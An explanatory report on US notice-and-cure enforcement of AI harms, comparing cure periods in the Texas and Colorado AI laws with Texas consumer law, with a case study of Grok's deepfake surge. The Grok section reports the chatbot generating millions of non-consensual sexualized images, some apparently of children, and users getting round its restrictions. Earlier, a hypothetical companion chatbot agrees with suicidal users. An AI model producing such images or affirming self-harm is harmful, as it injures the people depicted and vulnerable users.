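# Notice-and-cure enforcement when AI harms can spread in days

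## What are notice-and-cure enforcement and warning letters?

Under a notice-and-cure rule, a regulator notifies a company of an alleged violation, and the company avoids enforcement action if it fixes the violation within a set time after the notice, called the cure period. Cure periods in US state privacy laws are typically 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) have since applied the rule to artificial intelligence, both with a 60-day cure period.

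In a warning letter, a regulator alleges a violation and asks for correction, but usually keeps the right to sue at once. This difference from notice-and-cure matters most when harm spreads quickly. A widely used AI system can do large-scale harm in under two weeks, so a regulator that must wait 60 days before suing may act long after most of the damage is done.

### The three bodies of law and their enforcers

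Most cure periods are in privacy laws. By May 2026, 22 states had comprehensive consumer privacy statutes, according to BSA's *Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a chart from a software industry group. These laws let people see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them, and they require companies to publish a privacy notice. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, usually enforces them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) notes that the attorney general typically has this power alone and that private citizens typically cannot sue. A rule that makes the attorney general wait 30 days therefore delays all enforcement of that statute. California is a partial exception because it also has a dedicated privacy agency.

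Consumer protection law is broader than state privacy law. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its attorney general to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. The federal counterpart, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defines both terms in an overview of its powers (FTC, 2025). A deceptive practice is a material statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably. An unfair practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Most state privacy statutes also treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice.

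The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces federal securities law, which governs the sale of shares and other investments. Typical cases involve false statements to investors, price manipulation or insider trading. The SEC's closest equivalent to a cure notice is the Wells notice, in which staff explain the charges they propose to bring and invite a written reply. Staff may choose whether to send one, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. *SEC updates its Enforcement Manual* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that recipients now typically get four weeks to answer, up from two. The reply is a chance to argue against the charges, but fixing the problem does not oblige the SEC to drop them.

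### From suspicion to penalty

A case begins when a regulator learns of a problem, often from outsiders. The SEC's *How Investigations Work* (2013) lists investor complaints, tips and media reports alongside the agency's own market surveillance. State offices have fewer people to follow such leads. According to Stempson (2018), in the *Consumer Protection* chapter of a handbook for attorneys general, their consumer protection divisions have between two and 45 staff. These divisions have to rank their cases by factors such as the number of consumers affected and the severity of the effect.

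If the matter seems worth pursuing, the office investigates. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers or testimony that it can issue before any lawsuit. This can take a while. A company that receives a demand from the FTC may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it, and if the company still refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to enforce it. SEC investigations often last months or years.

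The agency then formally decides whether to act. The FTC needs "reason to believe" that someone is breaking or has broken the law, and SEC staff need authorization from the commissioners. Many cases then settle. State attorneys general can accept a written promise to stop, often called an "assurance of voluntary compliance", without filing a complaint. They can also file a complaint together with an agreed court order.

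When a case reaches judgment, the usual remedies are a civil penalty and an injunction. A civil penalty is money a company pays the government for breaking the law, and it doesn't require a criminal conviction. Most state privacy laws cap it at $7,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that disobeys risks further fines for contempt of court.

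Courts ordinarily hear both sides in full before they order anything. The exception is interim relief, a temporary court or agency order that stops conduct before the case is decided. Goldberg (2025), in *Temporary Blocks*, describes the two main forms in US federal courts:

- A temporary restraining order is the faster one. A judge can grant it without hearing the other side, if the applicant shows that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later could not repair. Under the federal rule, which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* reprints, an order without notice lapses after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to more time.
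- A preliminary injunction can last for months or years, until the case ends. The judge must first let the other side argue, and then weighs who is likely to win, the harm to each side and the public interest.

These orders can come very quickly. When several states challenged the 2025 executive order on birthright citizenship, a federal court granted a restraining order two days after the request and a preliminary injunction two weeks after that. Antitrust magazine (2017) points out that some companies first learn of an FTC case when they receive a restraining order or an asset freeze. "Emergency order" is the wider term for any measure that makes a company stop or restrict a product at once, with the full hearing held later or not at all. It covers restraining orders and stops that an agency imposes itself.

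### The enforcement clock

A cure period falls between the investigation and the lawsuit. The whole sequence has six steps:

1. Harm begins.
2. The regulator detects it.
3. The regulator sends notice.
4. The cure period ends.
5. The regulator files suit.
6. A court orders relief.

If the company never changes course by itself, people remain exposed to the harm for the sum of the five intervals between these steps:

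total exposure = time to detect + time to investigate and give notice + cure period + time to file + time to obtain an order

The cure period is the longest a company can take to fix the problem without facing legal consequences. It ends early if the company fixes the problem before then, and a cooperative company may need only a few days.

A hypothetical online shoe shop in Texas, where the privacy law sets a 30-day cure period, collects customers' details but has no privacy notice. A customer complains after six weeks, the attorney general's staff take about six more weeks to confirm the problem, and the shop ignores their letter. In a second scenario, the shop instead puts its customers' home addresses on a public page, a newspaper notices within two days, and everyone in the attorney general's office moves as fast as they can.

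| Step | Missing privacy notice | Published addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Regulator detects it | Day 45 | Day 2 |
| Notice sent | Day 90 | Day 4 |
| Cure period ends | Day 120 | Day 34 |
| Suit filed | Day 135 | Day 35 |
| Court orders relief | Day 150 | Day 37 |

For the missing privacy notice, the cure period accounts for 30 of the 150 days. Abolishing it would help less than halving the time before the letter goes out, which would save 45 days. If the shop had posted a notice five days after the letter, exposure would have ended on day 95, and nearly all of it would have occurred before the shop heard from anyone.

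With the published addresses, the cure period takes up 30 of the 37 days. Without it, the office could have had an order on day 7. A 60-day period would push the order back to day 67. So the cure period is a small part of the delay when regulators are slow to find a violation, but most of it when they find one immediately, which is closer to what happens with AI failures that make the news within hours.

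If a statute forbids the attorney general to sue during the cure period, interim relief such as a restraining order is unavailable too, because a plaintiff has to request it in a lawsuit. The attorney general would need another law that covers the same conduct and has no such bar.

### What a company must do to cure

The Texas privacy law has a typical notice-and-cure clause, which FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 541.154* reproduces. The attorney general must write to the company at least 30 days before suing and identify the specific provisions at issue. The company must fix the violation within those 30 days. It must also send a written statement that it has done so, provided documents showing how, and changed its internal policies if necessary to prevent a repeat. If it has the affected consumer's contact details, it must also tell them that it has dealt with the problem.

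For the shoe shop, this means writing a privacy notice, posting it on the website, sending the attorney general a copy, and perhaps making someone responsible for keeping it current. The attorney general then cannot sue over that violation, so the shop avoids a penalty, an injunction and the cost of a court case, even though it was out of compliance for three months. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, these laws still let the attorney general sue a company that failed to cure the violation or misrepresented what it had done.

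For an AI product, the cure will often be a model update, which here means any change to a deployed system's behaviour, whether by retraining, new instructions or new filters. It can also be a rollback, in which the company returns to the version it used before an update.

Some violations are uncurable, meaning that later compliance cannot undo their harm. The shop can take down the page of addresses in a minute, but it cannot recall the copies strangers have made. The Texas clause contains no exception for uncurable violations and does not itself explain what curing them would involve.

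### Mandatory, discretionary and expiring cure periods

Under a mandatory cure rule, the regulator must offer the cure period before suing. The Future of Privacy Forum sorted 19 state privacy laws in December 2025 and found eight with a mandatory cure rule that does not expire: those of Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia. Five others required the attorney general to offer a cure only after deeming one possible, which lets a regulator go straight to court over something like the published addresses.

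Under a discretionary cure rule, the regulator decides case by case whether to offer a cure period. Florida's law, which applies mainly to the largest internet companies, leaves that choice to the attorney general and sets the period at 45 days, according to the Network Advertising Initiative's *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* (2023). The Initiative, an advertising trade group, reads both kinds of rule as barring enforcement during the cure period once the state has sent a notice. On that reading, the regulator can choose whether to offer the period but cannot withdraw the offer a week later.

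Many cure rights also have a sunset, a date in the law on which they expire. After that date the attorney general may still offer a cure but no longer has to. BSA lists sunset dates for ten states, and all but Maryland's, April 1, 2027, had passed by December 2026. Colorado is on that list for its privacy law. The cure right in its AI law expires on January 1, 2030.

### How a warning letter differs from a cure notice

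Mandatory cure notices and warning letters both identify a suspected violation and call for a correction. After a mandatory cure notice, the regulator must wait before taking enforcement action, and a timely fix ends the matter. FTC warning letters are not formal enforcement actions and create no waiting period. The FTC tells recipients to correct the problem immediately and report back within several days, and it may or may not sue afterwards. The letters may be public, but the replies usually are not, so outsiders often cannot tell what a company changed.

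Some laws require notice but give companies no right to cure. Under the general Texas consumer protection statute (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.47*), the attorney general's office must contact a company at least seven days before suing. Stopping the conduct after that contact does not end the case, and the office can skip the contact if the delay would cause immediate and irreparable injury. The state's telephone sales law (FindLaw, *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 302.301*) also drops its seven-day notice when the attorney general plans to seek a temporary restraining order. The Texas privacy clause has no comparable exception, so the attorney general can face a 30-day wait under that clause in a case where the other statutes would require none.

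A letter can even leave a company worse off than if it had received none. After the FTC issues a final order against a practice in a contested administrative case, it can seek civil penalties from other companies that engage in the same practice with "actual knowledge" that it is unlawful. The agency typically proves this knowledge by showing that it had sent the company a copy or synopsis of the earlier decision. A company that continues the practice after receiving one can no longer argue in its defence that it did not know.

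## Which AI laws give companies time to cure, and on what terms?

The AI laws of Texas and Colorado both set a 60-day cure period, but on different terms. In Texas every violator gets the 60 days, even one that broke the law on purpose or did harm it cannot undo, and the right to cure does not expire. In Colorado the attorney general has to offer a cure period only where a cure seems possible, may refuse one to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, and will not have to offer one at all from 2030. Texas can also sue under its 1973 consumer protection law, which requires a much shorter wait. It relied on that law when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October 2026.

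### What the Texas AI act forbids

The Texas AI act took effect on January 1, 2026. The definition in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, decisions or recommendations. Chatbots, image generators and hiring software all fall under it. The list of things a private company may not do with such a system is much shorter:

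- develop or deploy it in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime
- develop or deploy it with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as a race or religion
- develop or deploy it with the sole intent of impairing people's constitutional rights
- develop or distribute it with the sole intent of producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes, or intentionally distribute a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child

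All of these depend on what the company intended, but a few duties do not. Health care providers must tell patients when AI is used in their treatment, and a company that breaches the state's separate law on fingerprints, face geometry and other biometric identifiers also breaches the AI act. The bans on social scoring and on some kinds of biometric identification apply only to government bodies.

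Texas legislators had considered a broader bill that would have outlawed AI systems that produce biased outcomes, even if nobody intended the bias, according to *Texas' AI Law Is Now in Effect* (2026), an overview by the law firm Duane Morris. Businesses objected, and the bill never left committee. Under the final law, unequal outcomes alone do not prove intent to discriminate.

The intent requirements probably leave many fast accidental harms outside the act. Suppose a company that wants longer conversations updates its companion chatbot to be more agreeable, and within two days the chatbot is agreeing with users who say they want to kill themselves. Unless the attorney general can show that the company aimed to encourage self-harm, there is no violation to send a notice about. If the company found out and left the update running for weeks, a court might be more willing to infer intent,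 though knowing about a harm is different from intending it.

Sole intent is even harder to prove against a general-purpose product. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, drew criticism because users could turn photographs of people, including children, into deepfake pornography. But an image generator that also makes birthday cards has other purposes. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, reported that California's attorney general had opened an investigation while Texas had taken no action against Musk. Texas's inaction is weak evidence about the reach of its act, because an attorney general can have many reasons not to act. Klibanoff also notes that Musk is backing the US Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general.

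The act also gives companies several defences. The court presumes that the company used reasonable care, and the state has to rebut that presumption. A company is not liable if someone else used its system in a prohibited way. It is also not liable if it discovered the violation through its own testing, through feedback from someone who believed there was a violation, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognized risk management framework. Read literally, this defence does not require the company to have fixed the violation, although a court might well interpret it that way.

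### How the Texas cure period works

Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The office must run a web page where consumers can report violations, and a report there lets it demand information about the AI system, including its training data, known limitations and safeguards. Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues conclude in *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) that the act gives the office no power to investigate without a consumer complaint. The office can still act on violations it finds while investigating under other state laws. The web page was due by September 1, 2026, eight months after the prohibitions took effect, and in late May Duane Morris reported that it was not yet live.

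Section 552.104, in the chapter by the Texas Legislature, sets out the steps that follow:

1. The attorney general determines that a company has violated or is violating the act.
2. The attorney general notifies the company in writing and identifies the specific provisions.
3. The attorney general "may not bring an action" before the 60th day after giving the notice.
4. If the company cures the violation in that time and sends a documented statement much like the one that the Texas privacy law requires, the attorney general cannot sue over it at all.
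5. If the company does not do all of this, the attorney general can sue from day 60.

The 60-day bar applies to an "action", in which section 552.105 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty, an injunction against further violations, and the state's legal and investigative costs. The bar therefore covers injunctions as well as penalties, and the chapter has no exception for emergencies. The only fast procedure it mentions is for defendants, who may ask for an expedited hearing if they believe in good faith that they have not violated the act.

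State licensing agencies cannot use the act to step in sooner. They can suspend a company's licence or fine it up to $100,000 for a violation, but only after a finding against the company in the attorney general's case and only if the attorney general recommends it.

The 60-day wait would do little harm if the attorney general learned of a prohibited system well before its launch. The act forbids developing such a system as well as deploying it. The state cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, but the text does not rule out an early notice or an injunction, so the 60 days could run out before the system harmed anyone. However, consumers are unlikely to complain about a product they have never seen, so the office would need a tip from an insider or a lead from another investigation.

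### Penalties and uncurable violations in Texas

A company that violates the act and does not cure the violation owes a penalty that depends on the type of violation:

| Type of violation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Curable, or a breach of the company's written statement to the attorney general | $10,000 to $12,000 per violation |
| Uncurable | $80,000 to $200,000 per violation |
| Continued | $2,000 to $40,000 per day |

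The Legislature recognized that some violations are uncurable and set a penalty for them at least six times as high as the penalty for curable ones. But section 552.104 applies the same 60-day wait to every violation, so the state cannot seek any relief in court before then, even if the harm is permanent.

Suppose a company builds an app solely to turn photographs of clothed women into illegal sexual deepfakes. The app has produced 500 images when the attorney general sends a notice. The company takes it offline on day 59 and submits all the required paperwork, but strangers are still sharing the images. If the violation was curable, the company has cured it and owes nothing. If it was uncurable and the court counts each image as a separate violation, the company owes between $40 million and $100 million.

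The act does not define "cure" or "uncurable", and it leaves the court to decide which violations are curable. So the attorney general would have to wait out the 60 days, sue, and argue that taking the app down was not a cure. The company would respond that it had done what the statute required. It could also have kept the app running until day 59 and added more images. The risk of doing so would depend on whether the court later classified those images as curable violations.

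The text also does not specify whether the daily penalty for a continued violation covers the cure period. If it does, a company that ignored its notice for 60 days would owe between $120,000 and $2.4 million for that time.

### The faster Texas consumer law

Texas's general consumer protection law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, requires the state to give a company just seven days' notice before suing, and none in an emergency. *Section 17.47. Restraining Orders* (Justia, 2025) requires the notice to describe the alleged conduct only in general terms. The state can also skip the notice if there is good cause to believe that the company would destroy records or avoid being served with court papers. The attorney general's consumer protection division decides whether an exception applies. The state also does not have to post a bond, which plaintiffs often must do to compensate the defendant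 if a restraining order turns out to be wrong.

The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, even if the company stops immediately. The court can add up to $250,000 if the practice was calculated to take money or property from people aged 65 or older. The penalties for disobeying an injunction are weaker, at $10,000 per violation, capped at $50,000. That is very little for a large technology company, although the state can ask for further penalties if the violations continue.

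Texas's case against Discord, a chat platform popular with teenagers, shows how quickly this law can work. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas AG Secures Temporary Restraining Order Against Discord* (2026) reports that the state sued on May 22, 2026 and that a court granted a restraining order the same day without hearing from Discord. Discord had to block sensitive content, open friend requests and direct messages by default on Texas accounts, and stop describing itself as "safe by design" where its practices did not match. The court scheduled a hearing for June 5, two weeks later.

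An order to change how a running product behaves for users in one state is close to what the attorney general would want against a harmful chatbot, although Discord was not an AI case. The court found that the settings injured Texans daily because they operated continuously on every Texas account, and that reasoning could also apply to a faulty model update. The whole case took much longer than the order, though, because the state had been investigating Discord since 2024.

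### Can Texas use the consumer law during the 60 days?

If the company also deceived people, the state can probably sue under consumer law without waiting for the AI law's cure period to end. The consumer law's remedies are "in addition to" those of any other law (LegalFix, *Section 17.43. Cumulative Remedies*, 2019). The same clause forbids recovering both damages and penalties under two laws for the same act, but it does not require the state to complete one law's procedure before using the other.

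However, a violation of the AI act is not automatically a violation of the consumer law. Under the statute, as quoted in FlawFinder's *Remedios Acumulativos en Prácticas Comerciales*, the state can base a consumer case on conduct that breaks another law only if the consumer law also forbids that conduct or the other law makes it actionable under the consumer law. The AI act does not make its violations actionable that way, so the attorney general has to show a false, misleading or deceptive practice. Examples in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* include claiming that a product has qualities it lacks and hiding known information to induce people to buy it.

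The list of examples is not exhaustive, and Paxton has read the law broadly. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, describe its use "well beyond traditional consumer protection" in lawsuits against Roblox, TikTok and Sony, and they mention investigations of AI companies. Paxton would have a fairly easy case against a company that advertised its companion chatbot as safe for teenagers if the chatbot encouraged them to hurt themselves. A case against the deepfake app would be harder if its makers had advertised it honestly, because its customers would have got what they paid for and the women in the photographs never saw an advertisement. A company that is open about doing harm might therefore keep its 60 days to cure, though a company that lied about its product would not.

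A company could also argue that a notice under the AI act blocks every lawsuit over the same conduct, because the act bars "an action against the person" without saying which law the attorney general would be suing under. The notice requirement in the Texas privacy law covers only actions under that law's own penalty section (Public.Law, *Notice of Violation of Chapter; Opportunity to Cure*). The company would argue that the Legislature left this limit out of the AI act on purpose.

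This seems the weaker reading. The notice concerns violations of the AI chapter, and the chapter's next section sets out the lawsuits the attorney general may bring over them, so it's natural to read the bar as covering only those lawsuits. The consumer law's clause on additional remedies also supports that reading. But the wording is loose enough that a well-funded defendant would argue otherwise, perhaps while asking a judge to lift an emergency order. An attorney general could avoid the dispute by relying on the consumer law from the start and never making a determination under the AI act.

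Texas followed this route when it sued OpenAI on October 23, 2026, nearly ten months after the AI act took effect. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), a report on a small news site, lists two counts in the petition, one under the consumer law and one under a state law on children's online safety. Neither count is under the AI act, even though some of the allegations concern the kind of harm that act covers. Texas alleges, for example, that ChatGPT promotes self-harm while OpenAI falsely represents it as safe. To sue under the AI act, the state would have had to wait 60 days after a notice and prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage self-harm. The consumer law lets it concentrate on what OpenAI told the public.

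Texas is also asking for far more than a typical cure. It wants the court to keep minors in Texas off ChatGPT and to require an independent evaluator's approval before OpenAI releases any new model there. The claims were unproven when Texas filed them. A spokesperson told Smalley (*Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, 2026) that OpenAI works with experts to reduce risks and wants AI policies that apply to the whole industry. The news reports do not mention a pending 60-day notice, so the case may never test whether one would have blocked the suit.

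### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaces a 2024 AI law, on May 14, 2026. The bill takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no company has yet used the right to cure that it provides. It concerns software that influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

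Developers of such software must document its intended uses and known limitations, and tell the businesses that use it about material updates. Those businesses must tell people that they use it. If the outcome is unfavourable, they must explain the software's role within 30 days and let the person correct wrong data. They must also offer human review, to the extent commercially reasonable.

Many of these duties are easy to perform late. A bank that forgot to explain its loan rejections can send the explanations after it gets a notice, and the delay will leave most applicants only somewhat worse off. A cure period suits this law better than it suits the Texas act, because the Texas prohibitions concern deepfakes, self-harm and crime.

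Colorado's law also largely excludes general-purpose chatbots. It does not cover a chatbot that only provides information or generates content, if nobody markets or configures it for the listed decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. The agreeable companion chatbot would therefore probably fall outside this law too, regardless of its maker's intent.

### Who gets a cure period in Colorado

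If Colorado's attorney general considers a cure possible, the office must send the company a notice of violation before taking any enforcement action. The company then has 60 days from receipt to cure the violation. The General Assembly set no criteria for deciding whether a cure is possible, which leaves the attorney general a lot of discretion.

Suppose a large landlord uses screening software that rejects 300 applicants, and the landlord never offers any of them a human review. Offering the reviews now might count as a cure. But the flats have gone to other people, so the attorney general could also decide that a cure is impossible and sue at once. In Texas, a court would decide whether a cure was possible, and only after the 60-day cure period.

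Colorado's attorney general can also skip the cure period for a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The office must be able to demonstrate such a violation, so a company could contest the claim and argue that the state sued too early. In Texas, most of the prohibitions require intent, so the companies that get 60 days to cure will mostly be ones the attorney general believes acted on purpose. Colorado lets its attorney general refuse those companies a cure period and keeps it for companies that made a mistake.

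The Colorado law doesn't define "repeatedly", and the violations need not concern the same duty, so a company that has already cured one violation can't count on being allowed to cure another. Texas doesn't restrict cures for repeat violations, so a company there could receive a notice, cure the violation, commit a different one a month later and get another 60 days to cure it.

Colorado has no separate exception for emergencies either. If a company makes an honest first mistake that it could still correct, the attorney general has to wait, even if the mistake harms people every day. Where the law does not require a cure period, the office can immediately seek "penalties or other relief", which would include a restraining order. If the state discovers another violation during a case, the court may count a fix within 60 days of written notice toward a lower penalty.

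The Colorado law also resolves the question that the Texas act leaves open, because it expressly preserves existing remedies under the state's consumer protection act, its anti-discrimination law and product liability law. The attorney general could therefore use those laws during the 60 days if the company's conduct violated them independently, but not merely because the company missed a disclosure required by the AI law.

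### Reporting and expiry in Colorado

From January 2028, the attorney general must report every year on how the cure right is working, including the number of lawsuits filed and completed, cure periods offered, cure periods that companies failed to meet, and cases in which no cure was possible. These figures would show how often companies cure violations in time, but to judge whether 60 days is too long, legislators would also need to know how many days each cure took and how many people the violation affected in the meantime.

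The reports will also stop early unless legislators change the law, because the clause that repeals the cure right on January 1, 2030 covers the whole subsection, including the duty to report. Only the January 2028 and January 2029 reports are certain to appear, so legislators would have about two years of data when deciding whether to renew the right.

There may be few cases to count. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, the office may take longer than 60 days just to find and confirm a violation.

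Side by side, the three laws compare as follows:

| | Texas AI act | Texas consumer law | Colorado AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a lawsuit | 60 days after notice | 7 days after contact | 60 days after receipt of notice |
| Who decides whether the wait applies | Nobody; it is automatic | The attorney general's consumer protection division can waive it | The attorney general, who judges whether a cure is possible |
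| Exceptions | None | Emergencies; risk that the company destroys records or evades court papers | Knowing or repeated violations; violations with no possible cure |
| Interim relief during the wait | None under this act | Available at once if an exception applies | Available at once if an exception applies |
| Effect of a timely fix | The attorney general cannot sue | The case can continue | The attorney general cannot sue |
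| Sunset | None | None | January 1, 2030 |

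## How fast can harm from a deployed AI system spread?

Around New Year 2026, Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images of people in 11 days and posted them publicly on the social media platform X. X first restricted the feature that made them about nine days after requests surged, and Indonesia blocked Grok soon afterwards. Lawsuits took much longer, with Oregon and Virginia, for example, suing in late November, more than ten months after the surge.

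Few AI harms spread as fast as Grok's or are as easy to count. Some build up over months, some happen once and cannot be undone, and some stay hidden until long after they begin. A 60-day cure period affects these cases quite differently from Grok's.

### How the Grok surge unfolded

On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that X users could edit pictures with Grok. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a transparent bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly, whether or not the stranger agreed or knew. *Live Coverage*, Harrison Dupré's running timeline on the news site Futurism, dates the start of the trend of such requests to the last days of December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that requests surged on December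 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

| Date | Harm | Company | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 24 | | Musk announces image editing with Grok | |
| Dec 28–31 | Requests to undress women and girls take off | Musk shares a picture of himself in a bikini | |
| Jan 2 | | Musk reacts with a laughing emoji | India gives X 72 hours to act; French ministers alert prosecutors |
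| Jan 3 | | Musk says users who make illegal content will face consequences | Malaysia announces an investigation |
| Jan 5 | Thousands of sexualized images an hour | | Britain's regulator contacts X; India's deadline passes |
| Jan 8–9 | Number of images on X falls sharply | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users | |
| Jan 10–11 | | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| Jan 12 | | | Britain opens a formal investigation |
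| Jan 14 | | X says Grok's account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing | California opens an investigation |
| Jan 16 | | | The Philippines blocks Grok; California sends a letter demanding that the company stop |
| Jan 21–Feb 1 | Grok's app and website still produce such images | | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restore access; the EU opens an investigation |

Regulators learned of the problem almost at once, because Grok posted its images in public. X had missed it in its own risk assessments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting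 that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

The company seems to have recognized the problem several days before it restricted anything. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), published on January 3, quoted a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The chatbot writes posts for that account, so this may not have been a considered company statement. But Musk had also commented by then, and the first restriction came five or six days later.

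### How many images were there?

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. Its researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made on X over 11 days, and used an AI tool to find the sexualized ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results:

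| | Images in the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualized images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

Sampling error would move the larger estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on just 101 images. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

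Mistakes by the AI tool could matter more, and so could the Center's definition of a sexualized image. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted realistic images of people in sexual positions or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. The researchers did not look at users' requests, so they could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok had made from scratch. The total therefore includes some images that harmed nobody in particular. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but the Center's definition is broader, and some of the images may not have been illegal.

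Conger and colleagues estimated a lower total of at least 1.8 million sexualized images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They found that 41% were sexualized images of women and applied that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted in those nine days. Their total is lower partly because they counted only images of women. Musk had sued the Center in 2023 over earlier research on X, so it is useful corroboration that a newspaper using a different method found a total of the same order.

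### Did X's restrictions work?

The restriction of January 8 or 9 greatly reduced the number of Grok images on X, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in photos. The standalone Grok app still generated pictures for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On January 14, X announced that no one, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal.

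Three groups tested the restrictions over the following two weeks:

- Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website had no such restriction.
- AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, analysed 2,000 user conversations on January 19. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that an "overwhelming" majority showed nudity or sexual activity, and that users could get around the restrictions through Grok's website or its separate image generator. That majority does not tell us how many of the images showed real people.
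- Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and told Grok that the people in them had not consented. Grok sexualized the picture in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 attempts on January 27–28, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

The share of Reuters' requests that succeeded fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few attempts the drop could easily be due to chance. The reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. Filters that could stop these requests were therefore available in January. But the reporters did not ask for full nudity, so many of the images Grok gave them may have been legal.

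Together, the tests suggest that X ended most of the flood of public images but that people could still make the same images in private. Under a notice-and-cure law, X could have documented a real restriction on January 14 and claimed to have cured the violation, while the Grok website still produced the kind of images the notice was about.

The restrictions also did nothing about images that already existed. Engadget reported that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X on January 15. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still open it. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Around the same time, SpaceX, which now owns X and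 Grok, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

In a November statement quoted in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company said that people who made such images broke its rules and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them. It was prompt by the standard of a 60-day cure period. If a regulator had sent a notice on January 2, the period would have run until March 3, and X announced both restrictions by January 14. But Grok had made all of the roughly 3 million images in the Center's estimate by about January 9.

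### What governments did

The national blocks were the fastest compulsory measures, but they came after X's first restriction and so missed most of the surge. They were also brief. The Philippines restored access after five days, when the company promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored it after 12 days, citing new safety measures, and Indonesia after 22. Reuters ran its second round of tests after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks, but its reporters were in the United States and Britain, so the results cannot show whether the promised safeguards worked in Malaysia or the Philippines.

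India's order was closer to a cure notice, with a very short cure period. On January 2, the country's IT ministry told X to remove unlawful content, review how Grok worked and report back within 72 hours, or face further legal trouble. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported the day after the deadline that the government had given no public update. Grok was still fulfilling requests for images of people in transparent bikinis then. Japan's government sent X a written inquiry on January 9 and had no answer a week later.

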